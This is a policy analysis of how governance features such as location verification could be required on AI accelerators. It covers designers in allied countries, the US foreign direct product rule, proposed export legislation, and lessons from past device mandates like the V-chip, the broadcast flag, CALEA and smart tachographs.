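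### Who designs accelerators elsewhere

South Korea has the strongest candidates. Rebellions, a Seoul company founded in 2020, has shipped chips for running trained models to customers in South Korea, Japan, Saudi Arabia and the United States, according to Jon Peddie Research's *Rebellions bets on memory-centric AI inference*. Its newest chip, the Rebel100 (earlier called Rebel-Quad), performs 2,048 trillion 8-bit operations a second (according to Rebellions' *Rebel100*), slightly more than an Nvidia H100.

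| Place | Main designers and products | Manufacturers | Weight at frontier scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Rebellions (Rebel100), FuriosaAI (RNGD) | Samsung and TSMC, with Korean HBM | None yet, but the best prospects |
| Japan | Preferred Networks (MN-Core), Fujitsu (A64FX, Monaka) | TSMC, and Samsung for a later MN-Core chip | None yet |
| United Kingdom | Graphcore (IPU) | TSMC | None yet |
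| European Union | VSORA (Jotunn8), SiPearl (Rhea), Axelera AI (Metis) | TSMC | None yet |
| Israel | NextSilicon (Maverick-2), Hailo | TSMC | Large, but through teams that Amazon and Intel own |
| Taiwan | MediaTek, Alchip | TSMC | Large, but as contractors to American vendors |
| India | Krutrim (Bodhi, announced in 2024) | No known volume production | None |
| Canada | Taalas, and Tenstorrent in its early years | TSMC and GlobalFoundries | Small, and mostly in American hands |

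Several of these companies don't compete with Nvidia. Hailo and Axelera AI mainly sell chips for cameras and other small devices. Fujitsu and SiPearl design CPUs, which the Chip Security Act would exclude, and Japan's next national supercomputer will pair Fujitsu's processors with Nvidia's accelerators. The important work in Israel and Taiwan goes into chips such as Amazon's Trainium, so a rule that binds Amazon already covers it.

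Few of these designers publish their sales. Epoch AI's sales estimates list no designer from an allied country, though they leave out startups. A training run the size of Grok 4's would need about 140,000 of Rebellions' Rebel100 accelerators running for 100 days. At an assumed $20,000 each, they would cost $2.8 billion, more than three times the $850 million the company has raised.

The Korean companies could still reach that scale within a few years if the government or the country's large conglomerates ordered in bulk. Hertz (2026), in *Exclusive CEO Interview*, describes South Korea as trying to use its lead in HBM to establish itself in AI computing. Japan's SoftBank is also worth watching because it owns Graphcore, controls the chip designer Arm and has far more money than any startup in the table.

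Much smaller numbers would matter for smuggling. A neocloud in Jakarta that disliked Nvidia's tracking software might be content with a few thousand Rebel100s.

### The foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule puts some goods made abroad under US export law because American technology helped to make them. BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* contains a version for advanced chips, with three conditions:

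1. The chip belongs in 3A090 or a related classification.
2. It is the "direct product" of certain technology or software under US export law, or it comes from a plant where at least one "major component" is the direct product of certain American technology or software.
3. The seller knows that the chip is going to a destination or company that the rule covers.

The second condition is easy to meet. A major component is any equipment essential to production, and BIS's *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024) confirms that this includes testing equipment. The equipment doesn't have to come from the United States if its maker used the listed American technology to build it.

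The Rebel100 shows how the test works. It combines four dies of 320 square millimetres each, which Samsung makes and packages, according to Tom's Hardware. Its performance figures are:

TPP = 2,048 × 8 = 16,384

performance density = 16,384 ÷ (4 × 320) = 12.8

The chip is therefore well above the 4,800 threshold in 3A090.a. Splitting up the package wouldn't help, because a single die has a TPP of 4,096 and the same density of 12.8, more than double the limit. The chip almost certainly meets the second condition too. Samsung doesn't publish a list of the machines on each production line, but every leading foundry buys essential equipment from American companies such as Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA. That includes TSMC, which makes FuriosaAI's RNGD, so the result is the same for that chip.

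The third condition has changed. The 2024 text covered chips bound for listed countries, including China and Saudi Arabia, and for companies headquartered in China, wherever they operated. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* notes that the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule widened the list of destinations. The November 2026 rule kept the resulting worldwide reach for advanced chips.

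| Buyer of a Rebel100 | Under US law in the 2024 text? | Under US law now? | Licence needed now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese university | No | Yes | No |
| Saudi data centre | Yes | Yes | Normally yes |
| Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The sale to Japan matters most for governance features. It needs no licence, but it is a re-export of a chip under US law. Read literally, the Chip Security Act would therefore require a security mechanism on that Rebel100. The Act would also cover an RNGD shipped from TSMC in Taiwan to FuriosaAI in South Korea. The Commerce Department might read the Act more narrowly, since the waiver clause implies that some foreign chips are not covered.

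Jurisdiction alone doesn't let US inspectors into a foreign company. BIS could fine Rebellions or cut it off from American design software, which would probably stop its next chip. But cutting off the software would be a drastic response to a late audit report, and frequent threats to do so would give allied chipmakers a reason to look for tools without American technology.

### Laws and purchasing rules that allies could write

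South Korea, Japan and the European Union already have their own export controls, and each could add a location requirement for the accelerators its companies sell abroad. Korean inspectors could then enforce a Korean law in Korean data centres. But Rebellions might have to meet three different accuracy limits with three sets of paperwork. In *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), Chatham House, a London research institute, also warns that separate national regimes leave gaps between jurisdictions, where circumvention tends to happen.

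Governments can also set conditions on which accelerators buyers in their own country may install. This would bind foreign designers even if the government had no authority over their factories. The United States would have the most influence, because it has about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance, according to Epoch AI data cited in *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026). China has about 15 per cent and all other countries roughly a tenth, so a designer that gave up the American market would have few other places to sell at scale. The conditions would need to cover installation as well as sales, because Google builds TPUs for its own use.

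Public purchasing is a quicker route, because a ministry can usually change its tender documents without a new law. It suits domestic chips, whose first large customers are often state-backed projects. Under the European Commission's 2025 plan for AI "gigafactories", each site would have about 100,000 advanced chips. A condition in those contracts would bind both Nvidia and VSORA, but private buyers could ignore it.

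The Cyber Resilience Act, Europe's main product-security law, will help a little. Most of its duties are due to start in December 2027, and they apply to any company that sells digital products in the EU, wherever it is based. Vendors will have to protect products against unauthorised access and supply security updates, which should improve the roots of trust in accelerators. But the law protects owners against outsiders, and it does not require location checks or meters. It also requires vendors to process only the data a product needs, so a vendor might have to justify sending location reports.

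### Pressure and persuasion over chipmaking equipment

The best evidence on how allies respond comes from chipmaking equipment rather than accelerators. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chipmaking equipment to China and began asking Japan and the Netherlands to do the same. Japan's controls took effect about nine months later, and the Dutch controls after about eleven. According to *Dutch minister says US chip curbs bill puts Europe at a disadvantage* (Stan, 2026), the Netherlands criticised the American restrictions in 2023 but introduced its own that year and has tightened them several times since.

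The United States backed its efforts to persuade allies with the threat of extending the foreign direct product rule to their equipment, which it could do at any time. When it extended the rule in December 2024, it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, but not South Korea. Japan and the Netherlands had controls of their own, and the exemption rewarded allies for aligning with the United States.

The MATCH Act would rely much more on the threat. Its main targets are ASML of the Netherlands and Nikon and Canon of Japan, according to CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems*. The U.S. Senate's *Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act* (2026) would give allies 150 days to match American controls on equipment sales to China, with one extension of up to 90 days, for a maximum of 240. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*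 (2026) would give them 240 days and one extension of up to 60, for a maximum of 300.

If an ally missed the deadline, Commerce would have to control that country's equipment, either directly or by restricting the American parts in it. Both versions of the bill would let Washington lift the controls once the ally adopted equivalent ones, and require it to restore them if the ally later weakened its own. The House text expires after five years, though ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* describes the result as almost immutable.

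The Senate text calls a diplomatic agreement with "positive incentives" the best path to alignment, but it creates no incentives and would only require officials to tell Congress which ones they had considered. It does contain one useful concession, an exemption for existing factories in China whose owners are based elsewhere, which would protect Samsung's and SK Hynix's plants there.

So far the threat has produced mostly lobbying. In November the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament, "We will not simply be told what to do," and said he would ask the US administration not to enforce the law. On 8 December IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026) reported that he was travelling to Washington to try to block it. Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, had said that the bill was too broad and might be delayed until the following year. This does not show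 what the Netherlands would do if the Act became law, since in 2023 it also objected before complying.

Allies have less money at stake in accelerators than in chipmaking equipment, so it should be easier to press them into agreement. None of their accelerator designers is nearly as valuable as ASML, which gets about a fifth of its revenue from Chinese customers. But a location rule would also cover every Nvidia chip in allies' own data centres, so it would affect more of their companies.

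The timetable would also have to be longer, because a designer whose chip lacks a protected key may need years to add one, while a government can rewrite its licensing policy in 150 days.

### Sovereignty, privacy and trust

Sjoerdsma's objection is mainly about who decides. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, similarly says that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation. The June text of the Chip Security Act gives them a specific grievance, because it would let an American cloud company certify its own chips in Frankfurt but would let a German competitor do so only if Commerce judged it reliable.

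Privacy law is a weaker objection to pings than it first appears, because a timed reply contains a chip's identity and a random number, which are rarely personal data. But Huizenga's June amendment would also let Commerce keep a record of the location and current user of every covered chip abroad, and would require designers, sellers and distributors to supply the details. Governments may not want a foreign agency to know how much computing power their defence ministries have. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* similarly notes that basic facts such as location and capacity could inadvertently reveal strategically sensitive information.

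Huizenga's amendment would require Commerce to explain in its proposed rules how they would work in countries with data-localisation or privacy laws, and to offer flexibility where those laws require it. The amendment doesn't specify how to resolve conflicts with those laws, so Commerce would have to work that out.

Distrust of Washington may be harder to overcome, and recent events have given allies good reason for it. A year after BIS said it wouldn't enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, Congress's audit office issued a decision on that policy, and the law firm Pillsbury concluded that the rule was still legally in effect. Companies had to judge the risk for themselves, and a Korean exporter could be breaking the rule even though BIS had publicly abandoned it. Chatham House calls recent American policy "inconsistent and mercurial" and advises middle powers to be careful about depending on AI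 systems they don't control for their security.

Geography would also be a problem for a system that only Washington runs. North Korea, another destination of concern under the June text, is about 40 km from central Seoul. A ping that might miss a move of 100 km can show that a chip in Seoul isn't in China, nearly 400 km away, but it can't rule out North Korea. Applied rigidly, the rule would require inspections throughout Seoul to guard against a relay cable across one of the world's most heavily guarded borders. Korean officials are better placed than Washington to judge that risk.

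### Sharing the servers and keys

Several governments could each run some of the verification servers. If a German agency owned the server in Frankfurt, it could time the chip's reply and send Washington a signed yes or no, while the customer's name stayed in Germany. This would answer most of the privacy objection. But a government might then vouch for a missing chip to protect one of its own companies. Requiring servers under two different governments to agree would make that harder. Governments could afford the extra servers, since three complete copies of CSET's smallest network would cost about $2.9 million a year at IAPS's price of $25,000 a server.

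Licences need stronger protection, since whoever signs them can switch off other people's chips. Suppose n states each hold a signing key, and a chip accepts a permit only if at least t of them have signed it. Then

states needed to issue an improper permit = t

states needed to block a proper permit = n − t + 1

With five states and a threshold of three, it takes three states to license a chip and three to shut one down, so Washington could do neither alone. If each state had an independent 5 per cent chance of misusing its key, the chance that three or more would do so would be about 0.12 per cent. But allies are not independent of one another. Washington could get the three keys it needed by putting enough pressure on two of the other four states.

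Split keys also don't protect against a back door in the chip or its firmware. The UN Scientific Advisory Board says that rival states would need multilateral audits of both, and suggests that the parties jointly build and guard neutral data centres for the most sensitive work. It reports no consensus on whether hardware verification between states is feasible. Expert estimates range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". Allies could accept much less verification, because they already share intelligence and are mainly trying to catch smugglers.

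Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, wants a multilateral body with a role like that of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would give a voice to countries that buy chips but don't design them. It would take years to negotiate, and the states with the most chips would have to give it real access.

A smaller group could start with mutual recognition. The United States, South Korea, Japan, the EU and Taiwan would agree on a common accuracy limit and attestation format, and each would certify its own designers. The South Korean designer Rebellions, for example, would be certified by one regulator in Seoul, and the other members would accept that certification. The group could not bring in Huawei and other Chinese designers because its members would have no way to inspect their chips.

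Easier exports would be the natural reward for joining. Huizenga's amendment already requires Commerce to recommend where it could relax export rules for chips with security mechanisms. If Commerce extended any relaxation to Korean-certified chips, Rebellions might be able to sell to Saudi Arabia without waiting for an American licence.

The MATCH Act's exit clause could provide the U.S. side of the bargain. Washington would suspend its own requirements for Korean chips as long as South Korea's had the same practical effect, and restore them if Korean enforcement lapsed. The allies would probably insist that the group, not Commerce alone, decide when enforcement had lapsed.

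## Past rules that bound every maker of a device

Since the 1990s, governments have tried to make all manufacturers build copy protection, wiretaps, location records and other controls into ordinary equipment. Where a legislature clearly authorised the rule, manufacturers built the required feature into nearly all new devices. But these features did not always achieve their purpose. Few parents used the V-chip, which blocks television programmes based on their ratings, and some lorry operators still tamper with tachographs, which record driving hours.

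Coverage times in the table are for new devices, except where it mentions older ones.

| Rule | Who had to act | Legal lever | Imports and small makers | Result or design | Time to full coverage | Evasion | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy protection in video recorders, US, 1998 | Makers, importers and sellers | Statute | Imports covered; two rare formats exempt until sales grew | A result, for one named technology | 18 months | Boxes that removed the signal | Nearly universal, then overtaken by digital copying |
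| V-chip in televisions, US, 1996 | Television makers | Statute and agency rule | Both covered; small screens exempt | A result in the statute, named standards in the rule | Nearly 4 years | Hardly needed, since parents could leave it off | In new sets, but seldom used |
| Broadcast flag, US, 2003 | Makers, importers and sellers of digital receivers | Agency rule without a specific statute | Both covered | A required response, with some choice of method | 20 months planned | Older receivers and analogue outputs | Struck down before it applied |
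| Clipper encryption chip, US, 1993 | Nobody outside government | Government purchasing and a voluntary standard | Neither covered | A design | Never reached | Forged key data, or other encryption | Abandoned |
| Wiretap capability (CALEA), US, 1994 | Telephone companies, with help from equipment makers | Statute | Foreign equipment covered through its buyers; small companies could seek extra time | A result, with an optional industry standard | 4 years planned, nearly 6 for core functions, longer for some companies | Encrypted apps | Widely installed, and later a target for hackers |
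| Counterfeit deterrence in printers and scanners, from the 1990s | Makers that chose to | Cooperation with central banks | Depended on the maker | Designs, mostly secret | No public date | Products without the feature | Widespread, but hard to measure |
| Smart tachograph, EU, 2014 | Tachograph makers, vehicle makers and lorry operators | EU regulation | Both covered | A detailed design | Over 5 years; over 11 for older lorries that cross borders | Magnets, altered sensors and borrowed cards | In force, with continued tampering |

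Seven hand-picked cases can't give a success rate, because well-known rules are easier to find than forgotten ones and the outcomes are measured in different ways. The V-chip was a success if the aim was to equip televisions, but much less of one if the aim was to change what children watched.

### Video recorders and televisions

The Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of October 1998 required analogue video recorders to respond to a copy-protection signal from the company Macrovision. The signal added pulses to a part of the picture that viewers don't see. The pulses didn't affect televisions, but they disrupted a recorder's automatic gain control, so the copy came out dim, noisy or torn.

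Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, a recorder conformed if it refused to record a protected programme or made a copy that played back badly distorted. Makers could choose either method, but their recorders had to respond to the specified copy-protection signal. Professional and second-hand machines were exempt.

Two details of the DMCA would be useful in a rule on chips. First, from the day it became law, 18 months before the main deadline, no maker could redesign a conforming VHS recorder so that it stopped conforming. A similar clause would stop a chip vendor from removing a protected key to avoid answering pings. Second, the law exempted Beta recorders until 1,000 were sold in the United States in one calendar year, and 8mm decks until 20,000 were. These thresholds counted all makers' sales of the format, so a maker couldn't stay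 exempt by splitting into several companies.

The mandate was quick partly because industry had already done most of what it required. Macrovision's signal spoiled copies on roughly 95 per cent of the recorders on the market, although makers had no earlier legal duty to respond to it, according to DVD Review's *Macrovision copy protection to become industry standard* (1998). A committee chairman later told a U.S. Senate hearing that industry had agreed on the standard first and Congress had then "validated the agreement in legislation".

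Even senators who supported the law didn't want to repeat it. In the Congressional Record's *Digital Millennium Copyright Act* (1998), John Ashcroft called the provision "a single, very limited, and carefully defined mandate". Patrick Leahy said it set no precedent for legislating specific technologies, and he and Orrin Hatch both stressed that it applied only to analogue equipment.

That limit left an opening for Sima Products, which sold boxes that removed the signal from a DVD player's output so that an ordinary recorder could make a good copy. EFF, a digital-rights group that took part in Sima's later appeal, explains that the signal doesn't survive when a device converts analogue video to digital form. The boxes went on sale in their final form in 2003, and Macrovision sued in June 2005. In April 2006, a federal court in New York ordered Sima to stop selling them, in *Macrovision v.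 Sima Products Corp* (S.D.N.Y. 2006). The court noted that Sima could have used a similar chip that respected the signal. The law worked against a company that could be found and sued, but only after about three years of sales. Congress was still discussing the wider gap at a later Senate hearing, *The Analog Hole*.

The V-chip also relied on industry standards. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 required televisions to let viewers block programmes by rating, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) chose two standards for sending and reading the ratings. Half of each maker's new models with screens of 13 inches or more had to comply by July 1999 and the rest by January 2000, according to the Federal Register (1998). The FCC had delayed its proposed dates to fit manufacturers' design cycle, according to Next TV's *FCC Approves V-Chip, TV Ratings*. The rule also covers personal computers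 that work as television receivers, according to the eCFR's *Program blocking technology requirements for television receivers*, so a maker can't avoid it by calling the product a computer.

Television makers complied with the V-chip requirement, but a 2007 Kaiser Family Foundation survey found that only about one parent in six had used the V-chip. Location verification could fail in the same way if every chip were able to respond to location pings but nobody sent them.

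### The broadcast flag

The FCC adopted the broadcast flag in November 2003 because film studios and broadcasters feared that viewers would redistribute digital television programmes over the internet. The flag was a short code that a station could add to its signal. Every new receiver would have to look for the code and send flagged programmes only to permitted outputs, such as analogue outputs or digital outputs with FCC-approved copy protection.

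The FCC's *Digital Broadcast Content Protection* (2003) regulated the demodulator, the component that turns a received signal into data. A company that made or imported demodulators could sell them only in a compliant product or to a buyer who had filed a written commitment with the FCC. That buyer could resell them only on the same terms. Without these conditions, a manufacturer could have sold bare components to an assembler who ignored the broadcast flag. A rule on accelerators could use the same method for dies that pass from a designer to a packager and then to a server maker.

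The FCC's broadcast flag rule gave small manufacturers no exemption. The FCC counted 554 American establishments making audio and video equipment, of which 542 had fewer than 500 employees, and judged the cost of recognising the flag too small to matter. Manufacturers had a lot of freedom because their protection had to withstand only an "ordinary user". The rule didn't cover receivers made before the deadline, so they would have continued to ignore the flag.

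Thousands of people wrote to the FCC to oppose the plan. Some worried about privacy and their use of television, and critics in the industry said it would cost too much, slow innovation and fail to stop copying. Nine library and consumer organisations then went to court. To bring the case, they had to show that the rule would harm at least one member. They cited North Carolina State University's libraries, which helped a lecturer put short television clips online for a Spanish course.

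The libraries won on the question of authority. The D.C. Circuit's *Amer Library Assn, et al v. FCC, et al* (2005) came on 6 May 2005, eight weeks before the rule would have applied. No statute specifically allowed the FCC to require the flag, so the agency had relied on its "ancillary" power to make rules that support its other duties. That power requires two things:

1. The subject must fall within the FCC's general authority over communication by wire and radio.
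2. The rule must reasonably support a duty that Congress has given the FCC.

The court held that the flag failed the first test because the FCC's general authority covered a receiver only while it was receiving a broadcast, and the flag took effect afterwards. It pointed to the All Channel Receiver Act of 1962, which expressly let the FCC require televisions to receive every channel. Congress would hardly have needed that law if the FCC could already regulate receivers as it liked.

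The court did not decide whether the flag was a good idea, and Congress could have revived it. A House subcommittee held a hearing that November, whose record is the House Judiciary Committee's *Content Protection in the Digital Age* (2006), but Congress never passed the necessary law. The FCC (2011) deleted the defunct rules more than six years after the judgment.

BIS could face a similar limit if it used its export powers to require meters in TPUs that never leave Iowa. A challenger would have a harder time than the libraries did, because export-control law exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review. But courts can still hear a claim that an agency has plainly exceeded its statute, and since 2024 they have not had to defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law.

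### Wiretaps under CALEA

The Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA) of 1994 put the main duty on telephone companies, not on the makers of their equipment. A company had to be able to isolate one customer's calls and deliver them to the police under a court order, without the customer noticing. Makers of telephone switches had to supply the companies with the necessary features at a reasonable price and in reasonable time.

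CALEA barred the police from requiring any specific design. A company that followed a published industry standard counted as compliant, and anyone who thought the standard was deficient could ask the FCC to change it.

Even so, compliance took a long time. The companies had until October 1998, but the industry didn't publish its main standard until December 1997, and the FBI thought it left out important functions. The FCC moved the deadline for the core functions to June 2000 and added several of the functions the FBI wanted. In August 2000 the D.C. Circuit sent some of those additions back to the FCC for a better explanation, and the FCC set a final deadline of June 2002. Many telephone companies got further extensions.

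Congress reduced the companies' resistance by authorising $500 million for changes to older equipment. The FBI spent much of it on software licences from the main switch makers, whose customers could then use the software. Because a few manufacturers supplied most of the switches, paying them was easier than reimbursing each small telephone company. The same approach could work for chip startups that can't afford to develop a location check.

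In 2005 the FCC extended CALEA to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary network. Universities and others sued, and in 2006 the D.C. Circuit upheld the extension 2–1. Judge Harry Edwards, who had written the broadcast flag decision, dissented. The cases differed mainly in their statutes. CALEA lets the FCC treat a service as a telephone company if it replaces a substantial part of local telephone service, so the FCC had a specific power to interpret. A chip law could similarly let Commerce add new kinds of accelerator that meet a stated test.

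People who want to avoid a CALEA wiretap can use an encrypted messaging app. The telephone company can still hand over the data but doesn't have to decrypt messages if it lacks the key. Hackers have also targeted the wiretap systems. In November 2024, US agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies and copied information that police had requested under court orders. A central record of every exported chip's location would be just as attractive to a foreign intelligence service.

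### The smart tachograph

The tachograph is the most similar of the seven to location verification, because it records a vehicle's movements for inspectors whom the operator may want to deceive. European lorries have carried tachographs for decades to enforce limits on driving hours. A 2014 EU regulation introduced the "smart" version, which also records the vehicle's position by satellite.

A sensor on the gearbox sends encrypted signals to a recording unit in the cab, and each driver inserts a personal smart card. The unit stores speed, distance and working time, and records its position at the start and end of the working day and after every three hours of driving. Later models also record border crossings. Roadside officers can use a short-range radio link to check a passing lorry for signs of tampering, then decide whether to stop it. This divides the work in the same way as using pings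 for routine checks and inspections for suspicious cases.

The EU prescribed the design in great detail because a Spanish officer has to be able to read a unit from a German factory in a Polish lorry. Each model needs three certificates before it can go on sale:

- a functional certificate, to show that it measures and records correctly
- a security certificate under Common Criteria
- an interoperability certificate, to show that it works with other makers' cards and equipment

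The keys form a hierarchy. The European Commission's research centre runs the root authority, which certifies national authorities, and they certify the keys in individual units and cards. No manufacturer controls the whole chain. Approved workshops install the units and inspect them at least every two years, which gives the system a physical check that most of the other cases lack.

New lorries needed a smart tachograph from June 2019, more than five years after the regulation. An improved version became compulsory in new lorries in August 2023, but Europe's service for authenticating satellite signals wasn't ready, so the Commission had to allow transitional units without the full authentication function. Older lorries that cross borders had to switch in stages by August 2025, while those that stay in one country can often keep an earlier type. The EU could require these replacements because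 its rules apply to vehicles in use as well as to new ones.

Drivers still cheat by putting a magnet on the sensor, which can make a moving lorry appear parked, or by inserting a colleague's card when they have run out of hours. The recording unit can detect the magnet by comparing the sensor with another source of motion data, but an officer has to look at who is driving to catch a borrowed card. The EU requires officials to delete data from radio checks within three hours unless it suggests tampering, and doesn't let them fine anyone automatically on the basis of a check.

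### Clipper and the printers

The White House announced the Clipper chip in April 1993. It encrypted telephone calls, and government agencies kept a copy of each chip's key, split into two parts, for authorised wiretaps. Private companies didn't have to use it. The administration hoped federal orders would create a market, and the government bought thousands of Clipper telephones, but hardly anyone else did. Buyers could get other encryption without a government-held key, and foreign buyers had no reason to trust a chip that the US government could unlock.

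The design also had a flaw. Each call carried a block of data identifying the key police should request, and a 16-bit checksum protected that block. In 1994 Matt Blaze of AT&T showed that a user could try random blocks until one passed the check, which would happen about once in 65,536 attempts. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could not find the key. The government gave up on Clipper within a few years.

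Makers also adopted counterfeit deterrence voluntarily, and it spread widely. Many colour copiers detect patterns on banknotes and will not copy the notes, and a group of central banks supplies detection technology to makers of imaging hardware and software. Many colour laser printers also add faint yellow dots to each page that encode the serial number and often the date. Researchers decoded one maker's pattern in 2005. People can avoid these features by using older equipment or software that lacks them, and the secrecy around the features makes it hard to say how many products have them or how much counterfeiting they prevent.

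Clipper probably differed from the printers in what customers lost. An honest buyer of a copier doesn't need to copy banknotes, so a manufacturer that added the feature lost almost no sales to its rivals, whereas Clipper affected every private call. Location checks fall between the two, because an honest data centre loses little by proving its chips are in Malaysia but may not want an American company to know how many it has.

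### What the cases support

The strongest lesson is that a regulator needs statutory authority. The broadcast flag rule failed because Congress hadn't given the FCC the power to impose it, even though the rule was detailed, had a workable deadline and was supported by the film industry. The Chip Security Act would settle the question of authority for exported chips, but not for domestic metering.

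Regulating sales works well for getting a feature into new products. The authorities could watch a limited number of manufacturers and importers without having to monitor millions of households. But it doesn't affect equipment already in use. If televisions last ten years and sales are steady, a rule on new sets reaches only a tenth of the stock each year.

An existing standard seems to save years. The video recorder mandate took 18 months and used a technology that most makers already supported, and the V-chip took less than two years once the FCC had chosen its standards. CALEA and the smart tachograph became law before their main technical standards existed, and both took more than five years. They were also much more complicated, so the lack of standards can't explain the whole difference. Still, these cases are a reason to doubt that every chip vendor could meet a one-year deadline unless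 Commerce had a ping protocol ready soon after the Act became law.

User hostility did the most damage to a rule when buyers could refuse the product, as with the Clipper chip, or when opponents found that the rule had a weak legal basis, as with the broadcast flag. It didn't stop CALEA or the tachograph. In several cases lawmakers reduced the hostility by restricting the uses of the required feature. The DMCA, for example, let film companies block copies of rented tapes and pay-per-view films, but not home recordings of ordinary free broadcasts. A chip law could similarly bar the Commerce Department from using location data for anything except export enforcement.

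### Where AI chips differ

Some differences make a rule on AI chips easier to apply. Hundreds of companies made televisions and computers, while TSMC makes nearly all of the leading accelerators outside China. The stock of chips is also growing so fast that new ones soon outnumber the old. If it grows by a factor of g each year and nobody retires any chips, a rule that covers only new chips reaches this share of the stock after t years:

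share covered = 1 − g^(−t)

If computing power keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, the rate Epoch AI measured, the rule would cover 62 per cent of it after one year and 85 per cent after two. This coverage helps much less with frontier training, because the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 would remain outside the rule, and a run the size of Grok 4's needs less than 1 per cent of them.

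The high price of accelerators makes enforcement harder. Under the DMCA, a court can award damages of $200 to $2,500 for each illegal device, which could exceed the price of a video recorder. But the maximum is only about 8 per cent of the price of a $30,000 accelerator, so a smuggler could treat it as a business expense. Deterrence would have to come mostly from criminal penalties and the loss of future supplies.

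AI chips also face far more capable adversaries. The broadcast flag had to resist ordinary viewers, and the tachograph has to resist haulage firms and the workshops that help them, but an AI chip may have to resist a government with its own semiconductor laboratories. No feature in the seven cases faced such an owner, so the cases provide no evidence that a governance feature would withstand one.

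The rules on televisions and video recorders fit custom chips worst, because the companies that design those chips may never sell them. CALEA and the tachograph rules are better models because they put duties on the companies that run telephone networks and lorries. A telephone company that built its own switches would still have had to make them capable of being wiretapped. A rule on frontier training could likewise apply to whoever operates a large cluster, including a company that designed every chip in it.
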